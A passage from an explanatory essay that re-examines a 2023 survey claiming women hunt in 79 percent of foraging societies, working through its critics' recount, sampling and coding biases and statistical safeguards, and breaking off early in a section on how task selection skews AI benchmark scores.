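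However, the broad definition makes the omissions harder to excuse. Most of the 18 missing societies also grow crops, including the Yanomamö and Shipibo of South America and the Maya. A survey that counts the Tsimane as foragers should also include the Yanomamö.

A strict definition favors the survey's result more. Only about five of the 18 societies would qualify: the Anbarra, Arnhem, G/wi, Nukak and Onge. (Even these overlap, because the Anbarra live in Arnhem Land.) Removing the survey's five farming and gardening societies and adding these five as "no" gives 46 of 63, or 73 percent.

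The critics aren't quite consistent either, since they fault the survey for including gardeners and then list gardeners among its omissions. They explain that they looked beyond foragers because they wanted to reproduce the study as closely as possible. That is a fair way to test how the team applied its own definition, but it doesn't show that the Maya, for example, were ever on the list of 391 societies.

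### The critics' lower figures

In the 2023 post, Venkataraman argued that any reasonable calculation puts the frequency of women's hunting "well below 20%". The calculations behind that claim mostly count a society as a "no" when nobody has reported women hunting there.

The lowest figure for hunter-gatherers, 7.3 percent, comes from *Why Do Men Hunt?* Gurven and Hill (2009) wrote that men alone hunt in 166 of 179 societies and that both sexes hunt in the other 13. They cite Ember's 1978 paper, so the count apparently goes back to Murdock's *Atlas*.

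The *Atlas* can easily miss women's hunting. Murdock graded each activity by which sex does it, and the grade for one sex "alone" allows negligible participation by the other, as D-PLACE's *Sex differences* entry for fishing shows. The entry for gathering also includes small land animals, as Murdock's food ratings do, so a woman who digs out lizards may count as a gatherer.

The two ways of counting can give very different results, as they do for the Ache of Paraguay. Between 1994 and 1999, in a sample of 25 Ache families, men killed 4,437 animals and women killed three. On Murdock's scale that would count as hunting by men alone, yet Anderson and colleagues list the Northern Ache as a society where women hunt. Gurven and Hill were aware of the difference, and wrote in a note that women's involvement in some hunting activities is "probably typical of most foraging groups". If hunting includes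 helping to find and chase game, their paper is therefore poor support for the idea that women hunt in only 7 percent of societies.

Venkataraman also searched D-PLACE's codes for hunting and found women's participation in 14 of 965 societies, or 1.45 percent. Twelve of the 14 are hunter-gatherers, almost the same number as Gurven and Hill's 13, so the two counts probably rest on much the same codes. The percentage is five times lower than Gurven and Hill's mainly because most of the 965 societies aren't hunter-gatherers, which makes 965 the wrong denominator for a question about foragers.

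When the 2023 paper appeared, Venkataraman was finishing a survey with two students. They searched the Human Relations Area Files, a digital library of ethnographies, for passages about women's hunting. They found evidence of it in 29 (15.6 percent) of the 186 societies in the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, which researchers chose to limit the effect of shared history. Many of those societies live by farming or herding, so this isn't the rate among foragers.

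The critics had 53 societies in all, and Venkataraman divided these by the 391 foraging societies on Anderson's list to get 13.6 percent. This is a better denominator, but the critics hadn't systematically searched all 391 societies. *The ecological and social context of women's hunting in small-scale societies* (Hoffman, Farquharson and Venkataraman, 2023), the published version of that survey, describes a systematic search of the 186 societies only. The critics added other reports they had come across or that Anderson's team had cited. For most of the remaining 338 societies on Anderson's list, then, a "no" probably means that the critics hadn't searched the ethnographies.

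In their own results, Hoffman and colleagues coded each statement about women's hunting as supported, contradicted or without evidence, and left the societies without evidence out of the percentage. Women hunted small game in all 38 societies with evidence. If they had counted societies without evidence as ones where women did not hunt, as in the 13.6 percent figure, the result would have been 38 of 64, or 59 percent.

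Even good data on hunting can miss women who hunt. According to Venkataraman and colleagues, only three of the 40 societies in Koster's compilation, the Baka, Tsimane and Martu, showed evidence of women hunting. The compilation also includes the Batek of Malaysia, yet Venkataraman and colleagues quote a 2008 book by Endicott and Endicott, who found that Batek women caught 22 percent of the bamboo rats. The likely reason for the gap is that Koster's data included so few women. Venkataraman's post mentions that Koster's team had warned against drawing conclusions about sex differences for this reason.

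Venkataraman has a good argument against applying the 79 percent to the societies that dropped out. The critics' search and Anderson's found largely the same ethnographies, with an overlap of nearly 80 percent. If women hunted in four fifths of the other 328 societies and ethnographers had written about it, two independent searches should have found many more reports, with less overlap. So there probably aren't many unread accounts of women hunters. But where ethnographers wrote nothing on the subject, women may or may not have hunted.

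Anderson's 63 societies alone can't establish the share of the whole list in which women hunted. That share would be 13 percent if women hunted in none of the other 328 societies and 97 percent if they hunted in all of them. In 2024 the critics, Venkataraman and colleagues, took a more cautious position than the post. They still cited the 7 percent and thought 79 percent far too high, but they left out the calculations based on 186, 391 and 965 societies. They wrote that a defensible estimate would require a full analysis of several hundred ethnographic reports.

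## How the 2023 survey decided that women hunt

Anderson and colleagues gave each of their 63 societies a single yes or no for whether women hunted. For each yes, they also noted whether the women had set out to hunt or had killed animals when a chance came up, and how big the prey was. They looked for phrases such as "women killed animals" and didn't count women who only went along to carry the meat home.

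The survey used the lowest possible threshold, counting women as hunters in a society on the basis of a single report. The team set no minimum for how often women hunted or how much they caught. They explained that ethnographers had too rarely recorded how many animals women killed, or how many calories those animals supplied, for a survey to compare the amounts.

### What one "yes" could cover

The Agta of the Philippines are the best-known case of women who hunt. *Contexts of Female Hunting in Central Africa* (Noss and Hewlett 2001) reports that most Agta women hunted, and that some were skilled with bows, machetes, knives, traps and dogs. The 2023 survey counts the Agta as one "yes". It counts the Hadza of Tanzania as another, although hunting supplied only 1.2 percent of the food Hadza women brought in. The Batek of Malaysia are also a "yes". Batek women caught 2 percent by weight of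 the animals hunted without a blowpipe, and none of those hunted with one.

Some of the marks depend on a few unusual people. Ruth Landes, who worked with the Ojibwa of North America in the 1930s, described some women who took up hunting. She wrote that they hunted casually or under pressure of circumstances, and that other women thought them odd.

A yes-or-no mark is a fair way to test the claim that forager women never hunt, and the marks do refute it. But Anderson and colleagues also inferred that "females play an instrumental role in hunting" from how widespread women's hunting was. Women's hunting can be widespread across societies and still be rare within each one. The same problem affects their finding that women took part "100% of the time" where hunting was the most important source of food. Because the survey set no minimum for a yes, this means only that each of those societies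 had at least one report of women hunting.

### What counted as hunting

The 2023 survey coded the Jahai of Malaysia as a society where women don't hunt because an ethnographer had written that "women never hunt". It coded the !Kung as a society where women do, although Lorna Marshall had written that women "never participate in a !Kung hunt" and Richard Lee that "Women do not hunt." Venkataraman and colleagues cite the pair as an example of inconsistent coding. Lee's table of the days people spent on each kind of work showed zero for women's hunting, and Venkataraman argues that Lee paid too much attention to women's work to have overlooked it.

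The coding is inconsistent, but it is less clear which of the two codes is wrong. Marjorie Shostak, who also studied the !Kung, wrote that women there can't be considered hunters "in any serious way", but added in the same passage that they collected lizards and snakes, and occasionally small or young mammals. The team counted killing any land vertebrate or bird as hunting, and the *Correction* adds that this applied whatever verb the ethnographer used, including "forage" and "acquire". By that definition the !Kung are a "yes", and the critics themselves recoded !Kung women as hunting small game "sometimes". The mistake may be the Jahai's "no", since someone who writes that women never hunt may not be counting small animals such as lizards.

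This definition is the strongest part of the survey's defence. Ethnographers often wrote that men hunted animals and women collected them, so a coder who searched only for the word "hunt" would miss many of the animals women killed.

However, the definition also disqualifies some of the survey's own codes. The critics found that the team had coded fishing as hunting for four groups: the Lardil, the Torres Strait Islanders, the Inuit and the Kalaallit of Greenland. The Inuit and the Kalaallit would keep their "yes" because the sources also describe women hunting. The study cited for the Torres Strait Islanders was about women fishing and collecting shellfish, neither of which involves killing a land vertebrate or a bird. Read literally, the definition would also exclude seals, and the "yes" for the Central Eskimo comes from two accounts of women clubbing seals or scaring them towards men with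 spears.

Ritual also complicates the classification. Iñupiaq men in Alaska consider their wives hunters because they believe a generous and skilful wife attracts the animals. Venkataraman and colleagues counted only active participation, not ritual. They still recorded the Iñupiaq as a society where women hunt, though rarely, because a few women there were good shots.

### How large is large game?

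The 2023 team sorted prey into small, medium and large. Where the ethnographer hadn't given a size, the team inferred it from clues such as the tools used. Matses women in the Peruvian Amazon struck animals with large sticks and machetes, so the team classed their prey as large.

Venkataraman checked the ethnographer's reports to see what the animals were. In one episode, a woman with a baby on her hip spotted a paca, a large rodent, and killed it with a machete after a chase. Matses women also poured water into armadillo burrows to drive the animals out. A paca weighs 5 to 13 kilograms, and the armadillos the Matses usually hunt weigh less than 8.

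The *Correction* classes game by weight and doesn't mention tools. Small game is under 10 kilograms, medium is 20 to 30 and large is over 50, so an animal of 15 or 40 kilograms has no class. The team also treated adult hoofed animals as large unless the ethnographer had called them something else, and this rule can conflict with the weights. For example, the Mbuti of central Africa catch forest duikers in nets. These antelopes weigh 5 to 25 kilograms, so they are large under the hoofed-animal rule but small or medium by weight. The survey records Mbuti women as hunting large game.

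In their recoding, the critics used a single cut-off of 45 kilograms, which is standard among archaeologists who study animal remains. The kangaroos that the Martu of Western Australia hunt weigh 30 to 50 kilograms, so they can fall on either side of it. Hoffman and two colleagues, who all worked on the recoding, drew the line at 15 kilograms in their own survey of women's hunting. A 20-kilogram duiker is therefore "medium–large" in their survey and "small-medium" in the recoding.

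The survey's best-known figure for large game, 33 percent, is 15 of 45 societies. Women hunt in all 45, so the figure isn't a share of foraging societies in general, although even the critics' abstract presents it as one. Adding two societies where women hunted game of every size makes 17, or 27 percent of all 63 societies in the survey.

### The critics' recount

Venkataraman and colleagues went back to the sources the survey cited and recoded all 63 societies. They used five levels instead of yes or no: no evidence, never, rarely, sometimes and frequently. They coded small and medium game separately from large game.

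The survey's records made this difficult. The table in the 2023 paper and its data file gave different references for 31 of the 63 societies, and the data file gave none for 15. The critics used independent coders with written instructions, and reported in an appendix how closely the coders agreed. Neither the 2023 paper nor its correction reports a measure of agreement between coders. Such a measure shows whether a rule is clear enough for two people to apply it the same way, though two coders can agree on a wrong answer.

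| Recoded frequency | Small and medium game, all 63 | Large game, all 63 | Large game, the 17 the survey had marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 23 | 32 | 3 |
| Never | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Rarely | 6 | 16 | 7 |
| Sometimes | 11 | 6 | 3 |
| Frequently | 21 | 3 | 2 |

Eight of the 50 societies with a "yes" had no evidence of women hunting or had evidence against it. For the Ganij of New Guinea, the only mention Venkataraman could find in the cited book was in a paragraph about breastfeeding. The source for the Maidu of California described snares made with women's hair but didn't specify who set them. The survey counted the Nootka of the Pacific coast of Canada as a society where women hunt large game, but the citations led through two other publications to a passage that begins "No woman would kill a whale."

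The critics found only rare hunting by women in eight more "yes" societies, including the Hadza. They also found mistakes in the other direction, since two of the 13 "no" societies should have been "yes". They coded women as frequent hunters of small game among the Maniq of Thailand, and found that women hunted rarely among the Kaiadilt of northern Australia.

These corrections give two new totals:

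- Any evidence that women hunt: 50 − 8 + 2 = 44 of 63, or 70 percent.
- Women hunt sometimes or frequently: 44 − 9 = 35 of 63, or 56 percent. (The nine are the eight "yes" societies with only rare hunting and the Kaiadilt.)

So the claim that women hunt in most of these societies still holds after the recount, even with the stricter threshold. But adding the nine omitted societies whose sources deny that women hunted lowers the share where women hunt at least sometimes to 49 percent (35 of 72).

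Judged by the critics' reading of the sources, the survey's coding errors leaned toward "yes". The critics found no evidence of women hunting in 19 societies, but the survey had coded eight of these (42 percent) "yes". They found evidence in 44 societies, and the survey had coded only two of these (5 percent) "no". The lean doesn't show up in the share of the survey's codes that the critics overturned, which was 16 percent for "yes" and 15 percent for "no".

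The recount also has mistakes. The critics used only the sources that the survey had cited, so they could miss women hunters recorded elsewhere. They entered "no evidence" for the Northern Ache of Paraguay, although other fieldworkers recorded Ache women killing three animals in the 1990s. They also found no evidence that Tiwi women in northern Australia hunted small game, but Hoffman and colleagues, citing a 1971 book by Jane Goodale, describe Tiwi women hunting opossums and bandicoots. The 2023 team apparently used the same book for the Tiwi but listed it in their table under the Batak of the Philippines.

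Other codes in the recount are probably too high. The critics coded Efe women in central Africa as hunting small game "sometimes", although one of the sources calls their hunting "a rare event" and another observer recorded none in 387 hours. Correcting these codes would change the totals by only a society or two. The 56 percent figure is still less certain than the 70 percent figure, because it is harder to tell "rarely" from "sometimes" than to tell some hunting from none.

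The count for large game depends far more on the threshold. Of the 17 societies where the survey had marked women as hunting large game, only five kept a rating of "sometimes" or "frequently": the Ainu, the Central Eskimo, the Mescalero Apache, the Agta and the Ayta. In the seven where women rarely hunted it, the reports are often about one person or a small share of the catch. For example, one Cree woman remembered shooting caribou with a rifle, and Martu men produced about 97 percent of the calories from kangaroo.

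The survey also missed some large-game hunting. The critics found that women hunted large game sometimes or frequently in four societies that the team hadn't marked for it, including the Kalaallit, whose women took part in communal caribou hunts. That brings the total to nine of 63 societies, or 14 percent. Under the survey's own rule, which also counted rare hunting, the total in the critics' table is 25, or 40 percent. Anderson's team counted fewer societies than their own rule would give, but almost twice as many as the critics' stricter threshold would.

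The *Correction* defended the survey's procedure and did not go through the disputed cases one by one. The team wrote that they had read all the material from cover to cover, without relying on electronic word searches. They added page numbers to the data table and described some of the objections as "ongoing, open questions in the field". They announced no changes to the codes or percentages. The page numbers address the complaint that nobody could find the passages behind the codes, but not the complaint about the missing minimum.

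### What the ethnographers may have missed

The survey and the recount both depend on what ethnographers noticed and wrote down. Bahrami-Rad, Becker and Henrich (2021) point out in *Tabulated Nonsense?* that each society's entry in the *Ethnographic Atlas* is based on the observations of at most a few ethnographers, "typically male and European". Hoffman and colleagues used work by 139 authors, 94 of them men, and male and female authors differed somewhat in what they reported about women's hunting.

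Some evidence suggests that the sex of an ethnographer matters. Post and Macfarlan (2020), in *Tracking Cross-Cultural Gender Bias in Reputations*, searched ethnographies for passages about people's reputations. Most of the reputations were men's, but as more women wrote ethnographies, the books covered women more and recorded more of their reputations. Accounts of women's hunting may have followed the same pattern, but they did not test that.

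Venkataraman and colleagues refer readers to Bliege Bird and Codding's 2022 comment, *Promise and peril of ecological and evolutionary modelling using cross-cultural datasets*, for a discussion of gender bias in datasets such as the *Atlas*.

None of these works estimates how much of women's hunting went unrecorded. Bahrami-Rad and colleagues compared the *Atlas* with answers from 790,000 people in 43 countries who descend from the societies it describes, and found positive associations. That is good evidence that the *Atlas* contains real information, but its codes can be right overall and still understate one activity that most observers found dull.

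*Extensive locomotor versatility across a global sample of hunter–gatherer societies* gives one reason to doubt that many big hunts by women are missing from the ethnographic record. It reports that ethnographers typically described running as something both sexes did, yet it found many examples of men running long distances to wear down prey and no clear example of women doing so. Observers who wrote about women running would probably have mentioned women chasing antelope for hours. The argument is much weaker for lizards and rats, which an observer could easily have counted as part of the day's gathering.

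Ethnographers may also have given too much space to the exceptions. Shostak heard about a !Kung woman who was so tired of her husband's laziness that she hunted for herself. Shostak never met her, and people kept pointing out that she was the only one. A story like that gets into a book because it is strange. With no minimum threshold, one such story is enough to code the whole society as one where women hunt. Ethnographers could have under-reported how often women killed small animals while leaving a record that makes women's big-game hunting look more widespread than it was.

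### How women hunt

Hoffman and colleagues asked what women do when they hunt, which the yes-or-no mark can't show. They checked each of 242 paragraphs from ethnographies of 64 societies against 21 statements, such as "women hunt in a group". The table again leaves out societies without evidence on a statement.

| Statement | Societies that support it | Societies with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Women hunt in a group | 26 | 30 |
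| Women take part in game drives | 26 | 28 |
| Children come along | 26 | 28 |
| Women use different tools from men | 21 | 26 |
| Women carry the meat or the hunters' loads | 18 | 20 |
| Women drive game as beaters | 17 | 20 |
| Dogs help the women | 10 | 11 |
| Women hunt close to camp | 7 | 7 |
| Custom forbids women some part of hunting | 12 | 28 |

Snares were the most common tool, followed by digging sticks, which women used as clubs. Hoffman's team found only two societies with reports of women hunting big game alone. Alyawara women in Australia used guns to hunt kangaroos, and some Woodland Cree women in Canada used them to hunt moose, caribou and bear.

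In a Mbuti net hunt, the men set up nets in an arc and the women complete the circle. The women beat the ground and shout to drive the animals towards the nets, and catch the slow ones by hand. When an animal runs into a net, the net's owner kills it with a knife or spear. Counting only kills would leave out most of the women's work, but counting everyone who takes part would hide that men do most of the killing.

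Some of the numbers in the table are weaker evidence than they look. The team used "beater" as one of its three search keywords, so its sample probably includes more game drives than a neutral search would have found. Ethnographers also have little reason to write that women did *not* hunt near camp, which weakens the seven out of seven figure for hunting near camp. The figure for prohibitions is more informative because ethnographers record both taboos and their absence. Customs restricted women in 12 of 28 societies, and even there women often hunted with tools that the taboo didn't cover. Taboos alone therefore can't explain why women hunt less than men. Hoffman's team put more weight on the danger of large prey and the need to look after children, though children came along on hunts in nearly all the societies with relevant evidence.

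Conditions like these can change within a lifetime. Hoffman and colleagues report that when researchers returned to the Agta in the 2010s, people said that logging had damaged the forest and reduced the game, and that there were fewer hunting dogs. No Agta woman under 45 had ever hunted. Two older women said they had hunted when they were young, which would still count as a "yes" under the survey's rule.

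## Why one-sided errors do not cancel, and how to test for them

Statisticians split the expected error of an estimate into two parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance

If researchers could repeat the whole study many times, the bias would be the difference between the average result and the truth. The variance would measure how widely the results scattered around that average. Only the variance shrinks as the sample grows. For a share p in a random sample of n cases, the variance is p(1 − p) ÷ n.

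For 50 of 63 societies, the standard error is √(0.79 × 0.21 ÷ 63), or about 5.1 percentage points, which gives the usual 95 percent margin of about ten points either way. If the survey's method also pushed the result up by ten points, the typical error would be √(10² + 5.1²), or 11.2 points. It would still be 10.1 points with ten times as many societies and 10.0 with a hundred times as many. That hundredfold increase would shrink the stated margin from ten points to one, so the result would look far more certain even though the typical error had fallen by only about one point.

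Researchers can rarely measure a bias directly, because they would need to know the true value, but for some opinion surveys they do. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared three surveys with official counts of COVID-19 vaccinations. One survey collected about 250,000 responses a week from Facebook users. By May 2021 it overestimated the share of American adults with at least one dose by 17 percentage points, while a panel with about 1,000 responses at a time was off by only 4. The panel's organisers recruited people by post and gave tablets to those without internet access at home. The Facebook sample had too few people without a degree, and its weights did not correct for education.

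Bradley and colleagues calculated that by April 2021 a week of Facebook responses was less accurate than a random sample of ten people. The size of a random sample that would typically miss by the same amount is p(1 − p) ÷ error², where p is the true proportion. If women really hunt in 62 percent of foraging societies, the 2023 survey of 63 societies was off by 17 points, about as accurate as a random sample of eight.

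Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, did the same calculation for a survey of 60,000 Americans around the 2024 presidential election. The 4,222 respondents in Texas predicted Donald Trump's share of the vote no more accurately than 19 random ones would have, and the 85 in Vermont no more accurately than 12. Texas had nearly fifty times as many respondents as Vermont, but the extra respondents added almost no accuracy. These figures are for the sample before its final weighting, which uses the election result.

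Widening the margin of error by a fixed factor does not solve the problem of bias. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 American polls with the election results and found a typical error of 3.5 points, about twice what the stated margins implied. A reader commenting on *Survey Statistics* (2026), a blog post about the study, pointed out that doubling the margin to match would not always be enough, because bias does not usually depend on sample size. For example, doubling a one-point margin gives two points, which would not cover a ten-point bias. One of the study's co-authors agreed that doubling should not be a general rule.

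Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), designers of the Facebook survey, argued in *Big data, big problems* that it served its main purpose well, which was to compare times, places and groups, and that Bradley's framework only judges how well a survey estimates one share for a whole population. A constant bias cancels out of a comparison, since two figures that are both ten points too high still differ by the right amount. But the bias in the vaccination figures grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so the survey also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. Anyone who relies on a biased measure for comparisons needs evidence that the bias stays the same.

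### The 79 percent under other choices

Errors in the hunting survey's sample and coding both raised the headline figure, so correcting both lowers it more than correcting either alone. The table combines the sample corrections with the recoding by Venkataraman and colleagues. Omitted societies always count as a "no".

| Sample | Societies | Survey's own codes | Recoded, any hunting | Recoded, at least "sometimes" |
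|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 63 | 50 (79%) | 44 (70%) | 35 (56%) |
| Related groups merged | 57 | 44 (77%) | 38 (67%) | 29 (51%) |
| Strict foragers only, with the 5 omitted ones | 63 | 46 (73%) | 41 (65%) | 32 (51%) |
| With the 9 omitted societies whose sources deny that women hunted | 72 | 50 (69%) | 44 (61%) | 35 (49%) |
| With all 18 omitted societies | 81 | 50 (62%) | 44 (54%) | 35 (43%) |
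| With all 18, and related groups merged | 75 | 44 (59%) | 38 (51%) | 29 (39%) |

Adding the 18 omitted societies lowers the published figure by 18 points, and recoding lowers it by 10. The two corrections together lower it by 25 points, to 54 percent. If one error had lowered the figure instead of raising it, the two would have partly offset each other, and the published figure might have been close to right by luck.

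Anderson and colleagues predicted that women would contribute to hunting in more than half of foraging societies. This holds in all 12 cells where any hunting by women counts, though the lowest is barely over half, at 38 of 75 societies. It holds in only three of the six cells where a society counts only if women hunt at least sometimes, and in two of those three a single society would change the result.

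The table is a small multiverse analysis. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) describes this method as computing the result under every combination of reasonable choices the analyst can come up with. A specification curve, a related method, plots all the results in order of size, with the choices behind each one marked underneath. Both methods show which choices matter. Here, merging related groups lowers the result by two to five points, while raising the threshold from any hunting to "sometimes" lowers it by 11 to 16. How often women must hunt to count therefore matters much more than whether the Efe and the Mbuti are one case or two.

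The published figure is the highest of the 18, but most of the alternatives come from the survey's critics, who were looking for reasons why it was too high, so its rank is only limited evidence against it. Adding ten more omitted societies where women do hunt would raise the 54 percent estimate to 59 percent (54 of 91). In 15 of the 18 cells, more than half of the societies have women hunters. That doesn't make it 83 percent likely that women hunt in most societies, because anyone could change the share of cells by adding rows that barely differ from the existing ones.

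### How selection alone can produce a high figure

The table says nothing about the hundreds of societies that dropped out of the survey because the team found no usable evidence on them. A short formula gives the effect of losing them unevenly. Suppose that women hunt in a share p of all societies, and that societies where women hunt are r times as likely to get into the sample. If q is the chance of getting in for a society where women don't hunt, then the chance for one where they do is rq. Out of N societies, the sample will contain N × p × rq with women hunters and N × (1 − p) × q without. Dividing the number with women hunters by the total gives

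observed share = pr ÷ (pr + 1 − p)

Both N and q cancel, which is why a larger survey with the same lean gets the same wrong answer.

If women hunted in 30 percent of societies, an r of about 9 would produce the survey's 79 percent, since 0.3 × 9 ÷ (0.3 × 9 + 0.7) = 0.79. On a list of 391 societies, the survey would then have included 50 of the 117 where women hunt (43 percent) but only 13 of the 274 where they don't (5 percent).

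That is a strong lean, but the survey required stronger evidence for a "no" than for a "yes," which could have unintentionally produced some of it.

A weaker lean would still leave women hunting in most societies. With an r of 2, the true share would be 66 percent. It drops below half only when r passes 3.8, or 2.3 if the critics' codes are right. Gurven and Hill's figure of 7.3 percent would need an r of 49. That figure would also mean that only 29 of the 391 societies had women hunters, yet the survey counted 32 among the societies in D-PLACE. Even if some of those 32 are coded wrongly, selection can hardly explain the whole gap between 7 and 79 percent. Much of it probably comes from different ideas of what counts as hunting.

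Nobody has measured r. Researchers could estimate it by randomly sampling a few dozen of the dropped societies and searching for everything written about them.

### When every fault points the same way

The critics charged that the survey's failures of method all favoured its thesis. If a study involves k independent choices, each as likely to push the result up as down, the chance that all of them push it the same way is 2^(1−k). That is one in four for three choices and one in 256 for nine. The critics listed seven problems with the coding and at least two with the sampling, so the pattern would be unlikely to arise by accident if those problems were independent and each was equally likely to lean either way.

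Most of the nine faults barely change the figure, and the team's habit of stopping reading early could only have hidden women hunters. Three faults make a large difference: the omitted societies, the "yes" codes without evidence behind them, and the lack of a minimum. If these three were independent and each equally likely to lean either way, they would all lean the same way a quarter of the time.

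The three are not independent either. A team that thinks any report of a woman killing an animal is worth knowing about will set no minimum, read doubtful passages generously and look for sources where such reports are common. Election polls have the same problem. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found no overall lean towards either party across 608 elections, but polls of the same election tended to miss in the same direction, by about two points on average. Different polling firms have trouble reaching the same groups of people and use similar rules to guess who will vote, so ten polls may all underestimate one candidate for the same reason.

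Critics who doubt a high figure also tend to start by checking the cases that raise it, so the errors they find all raise it. Venkataraman and colleagues avoided this by recoding all 63 societies, and found eight wrong "yes" codes and two wrong "no" codes. Ten tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly about 11 percent of the time, so these counts are only weak evidence that the errors lean one way.

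Comparing error rates is a better test. The eight wrong "yes" codes all fall among the 19 societies where the critics found no evidence of women hunting. If the ten mistakes had been scattered at random over the 63 societies, the chance of at least eight landing among those 19 would be less than one in a thousand. This is good evidence that the coding leaned towards "yes", if the critics read the sources correctly.

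One-sided errors aren't evidence of bad faith. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, tested how careful people end up making them. They gave a data task to 1,036 applicants for research jobs at the World Bank. The applicants first read about six trials in which teaching pupils at their own level had raised test scores, and most predicted a similar benefit in a new trial. They then estimated the effect from data for two states, one after the other. An accompanying guide explained that the number 99 marked missing scores. The true effect was about zero, and anyone who forgot to remove the 99s got a wrong answer.

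Ferman and Finamor varied whether the mistake first made the programme look helpful, as applicants expected, or harmful, with half the applicants in each group. Applicants were almost 20 percent more likely to catch the mistake when it made the programme look harmful.

Errors that start out balanced can end up lopsided if a team catches more of the ones that go against its hypothesis. Suppose a team makes 100 mistakes, half in each direction, and catches 50 percent of those that support its hypothesis and 60 percent of the others. That leaves 25 mistakes in favour and 20 against. A more careful team that caught 80 and 96 percent would leave only 12 mistakes, but ten of them would favour its hypothesis. So honest and even diligent work can leave errors that nearly all lean one way. The lean still needs correcting, because it biases the results by the same amount whatever its cause.

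### Many teams, one set of data

Researchers can also test how much a result depends on the analyst by having several people analyse the same data. Aczel and colleagues did this for 100 published studies in the social and behavioural sciences. At least five analysts examined one claim from each study, for a total of 504 reanalyses by 457 analysts. They reached the original conclusion in 74 percent of the reanalyses, found no clear effect in 24 percent and found the opposite in 2 percent. For 34 of the 100 claims, every analyst agreed with the original study.

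The size of the effects varied more than the conclusions. Of the new estimates, 34 percent were within 0.05 standard deviations of the original, and 57 percent were within 0.2. Larger samples did not make the analysts agree more, so their choices added uncertainty that the usual margin of error does not include.

The new estimates also leaned toward smaller effects. If the original researchers' choices had been as likely to shrink an effect as to enlarge it, the reanalyses should have come out larger about as often as smaller. Instead, the average effect fell from 0.73 to 0.49 standard deviations, and the median from 0.43 to 0.35. Sampling luck can't explain this, because the reanalysts used the same data as the original researchers. The original researchers may have preferred analyses that gave large effects, or the reanalysts may have been too cautious, and Aczel and colleagues left both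 possibilities open.

*Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) examines whether analysts' opinions steer their results. It uses an experiment in which 71 teams received the same data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before starting, the 158 researchers said whether they wanted tougher or looser immigration laws. The teams' 1,253 estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

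Borjas and Breznau reported that teams in favour of immigration found more positive effects, while teams against it found more negative ones. The average difference was small before adjusting for the researchers' discipline and experience. After adjustment, it was as large as the distance between the 16th and 63rd percentiles of all the estimates. Five decisions about how to set up the analysis accounted for about two thirds of the adjusted gap.

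The finding is in dispute. Auspurg and Brüderl argued in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* (2026) that a programming error in effect excluded 80 estimates from four teams whose results contradicted the hypothesis. When they restored these estimates, the link with ideology was no longer statistically significant. Borjas and Breznau denied in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026) that there was an error, and stood by their conclusions. An earlier analysis of the same experiment, co-written by Breznau, found that researchers' characteristics did not explain the differences.

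A result that depends on how one treats four teams is weak evidence that opinions shape findings. The wide spread of estimates doesn't depend on those teams, and it shows that competent people can get very different answers from the same data.

### Safeguards and what they achieve

The simplest protection is preregistration, which means fixing the rules and publishing them before seeing the results. Aczel and colleagues list it among the reforms that scientists have recommended, although they did not measure its effect. In their own study, they decided in advance that two effects would count as the same if they were within 0.05 standard deviations of each other, so readers can tell that they did not pick the 34 percent over the 57 percent afterwards because it was more striking.

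Preregistering the hunting survey would have fixed the definition of large game before anyone had to classify a paca. But preregistration only stops researchers from changing their rules later. A rule that one report is enough for a "yes", or that a "no" needs more evidence, would bias the results just as much if the team had announced it in advance.

Recording the exact passage behind each code makes errors easier to find. The survey coded women as hunting small or medium game in 28 societies. Venkataraman could confirm 21 of these and found no reference for the other seven. In 15 of the 63 societies, the evidence came from a source that the survey didn't cite but one of its cited sources had used. Venkataraman and two students logged the evidence for their own survey by paragraph, so a reader can challenge one code without repeating the whole search. A log can't reveal passages or societies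 that a team never looked at.

In blind double coding, two people code each text separately without knowing the hypothesis or each other's answers. Ferman and Finamor's experiment did not test this method, but it suggests the method should help, because coders who don't know which answer the team expects have no reason to recheck only the surprising ones. Blinding the coders can't correct a coding rule that itself favors one answer.

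Asking experts to judge the quality of methods is less reliable. In the immigration experiment, researchers scored each other's models without knowing whose they were, and gave lower marks to teams with strong views on either side than to moderate teams. But in the study by Aczel and colleagues, analyses that reviewers rated as high quality agreed with the original conclusions slightly less often than those rated as medium. If good methods led everyone to the same answer, the high-quality analyses would probably have agreed more often.

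The best check is an independent measure of the truth. Chooi used the bias in a 2016 election survey to correct a 2024 survey, and the typical error in Trump's vote share fell from 13 points to 5. This worked because the bias was similar in both years. If the bias had changed, a correction based on old results could have increased the error.

A small random sample could give anthropologists part of the check that pollsters get from an election result. Forty societies drawn at random from a full list and researched thoroughly would give an estimate with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, which is wide but narrow enough to tell 30 percent from 79. Some of the forty would have no useful evidence on women's hunting. Counting these first as "no" and then as "yes" would give a lower and an upper limit, and the gap between them would show how much the estimate depends on what ethnographers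 never wrote down.

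## How the choice of tasks tilts an AI score

AI researchers rarely have a full list of tasks to sample from, whereas anthropologists can list the societies they study. The researchers want to measure a capability, such as programming or mathematical reasoning, that nobody can observe directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls such a capability a construct, a term from the social sciences. Researchers collect tasks that seem to require the capability and treat the share of successes as an indicator of it.

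When some kinds of task are more likely than others to get into a benchmark, the selection formula from the hunting survey applies. Suppose a model can do 30 percent of real programming jobs. If the jobs it can do are four times as likely as the rest to become benchmark tasks, the model will score 63 percent. If they are a quarter as likely, it will score 10 percent.

### How researchers gather tasks

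*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and recorded how each benchmark's developers had picked its tasks. Many developers combined several methods, so the first column of percentages adds up to more than 100.

| Method | Used at least partly | Used exclusively |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted: define a range of tasks and choose deliberately within it | 55.2% | 17.5% |
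| Criterion: keep the items that meet stated rules | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Convenience: take what is readily available | 39.3% | 12.3% |
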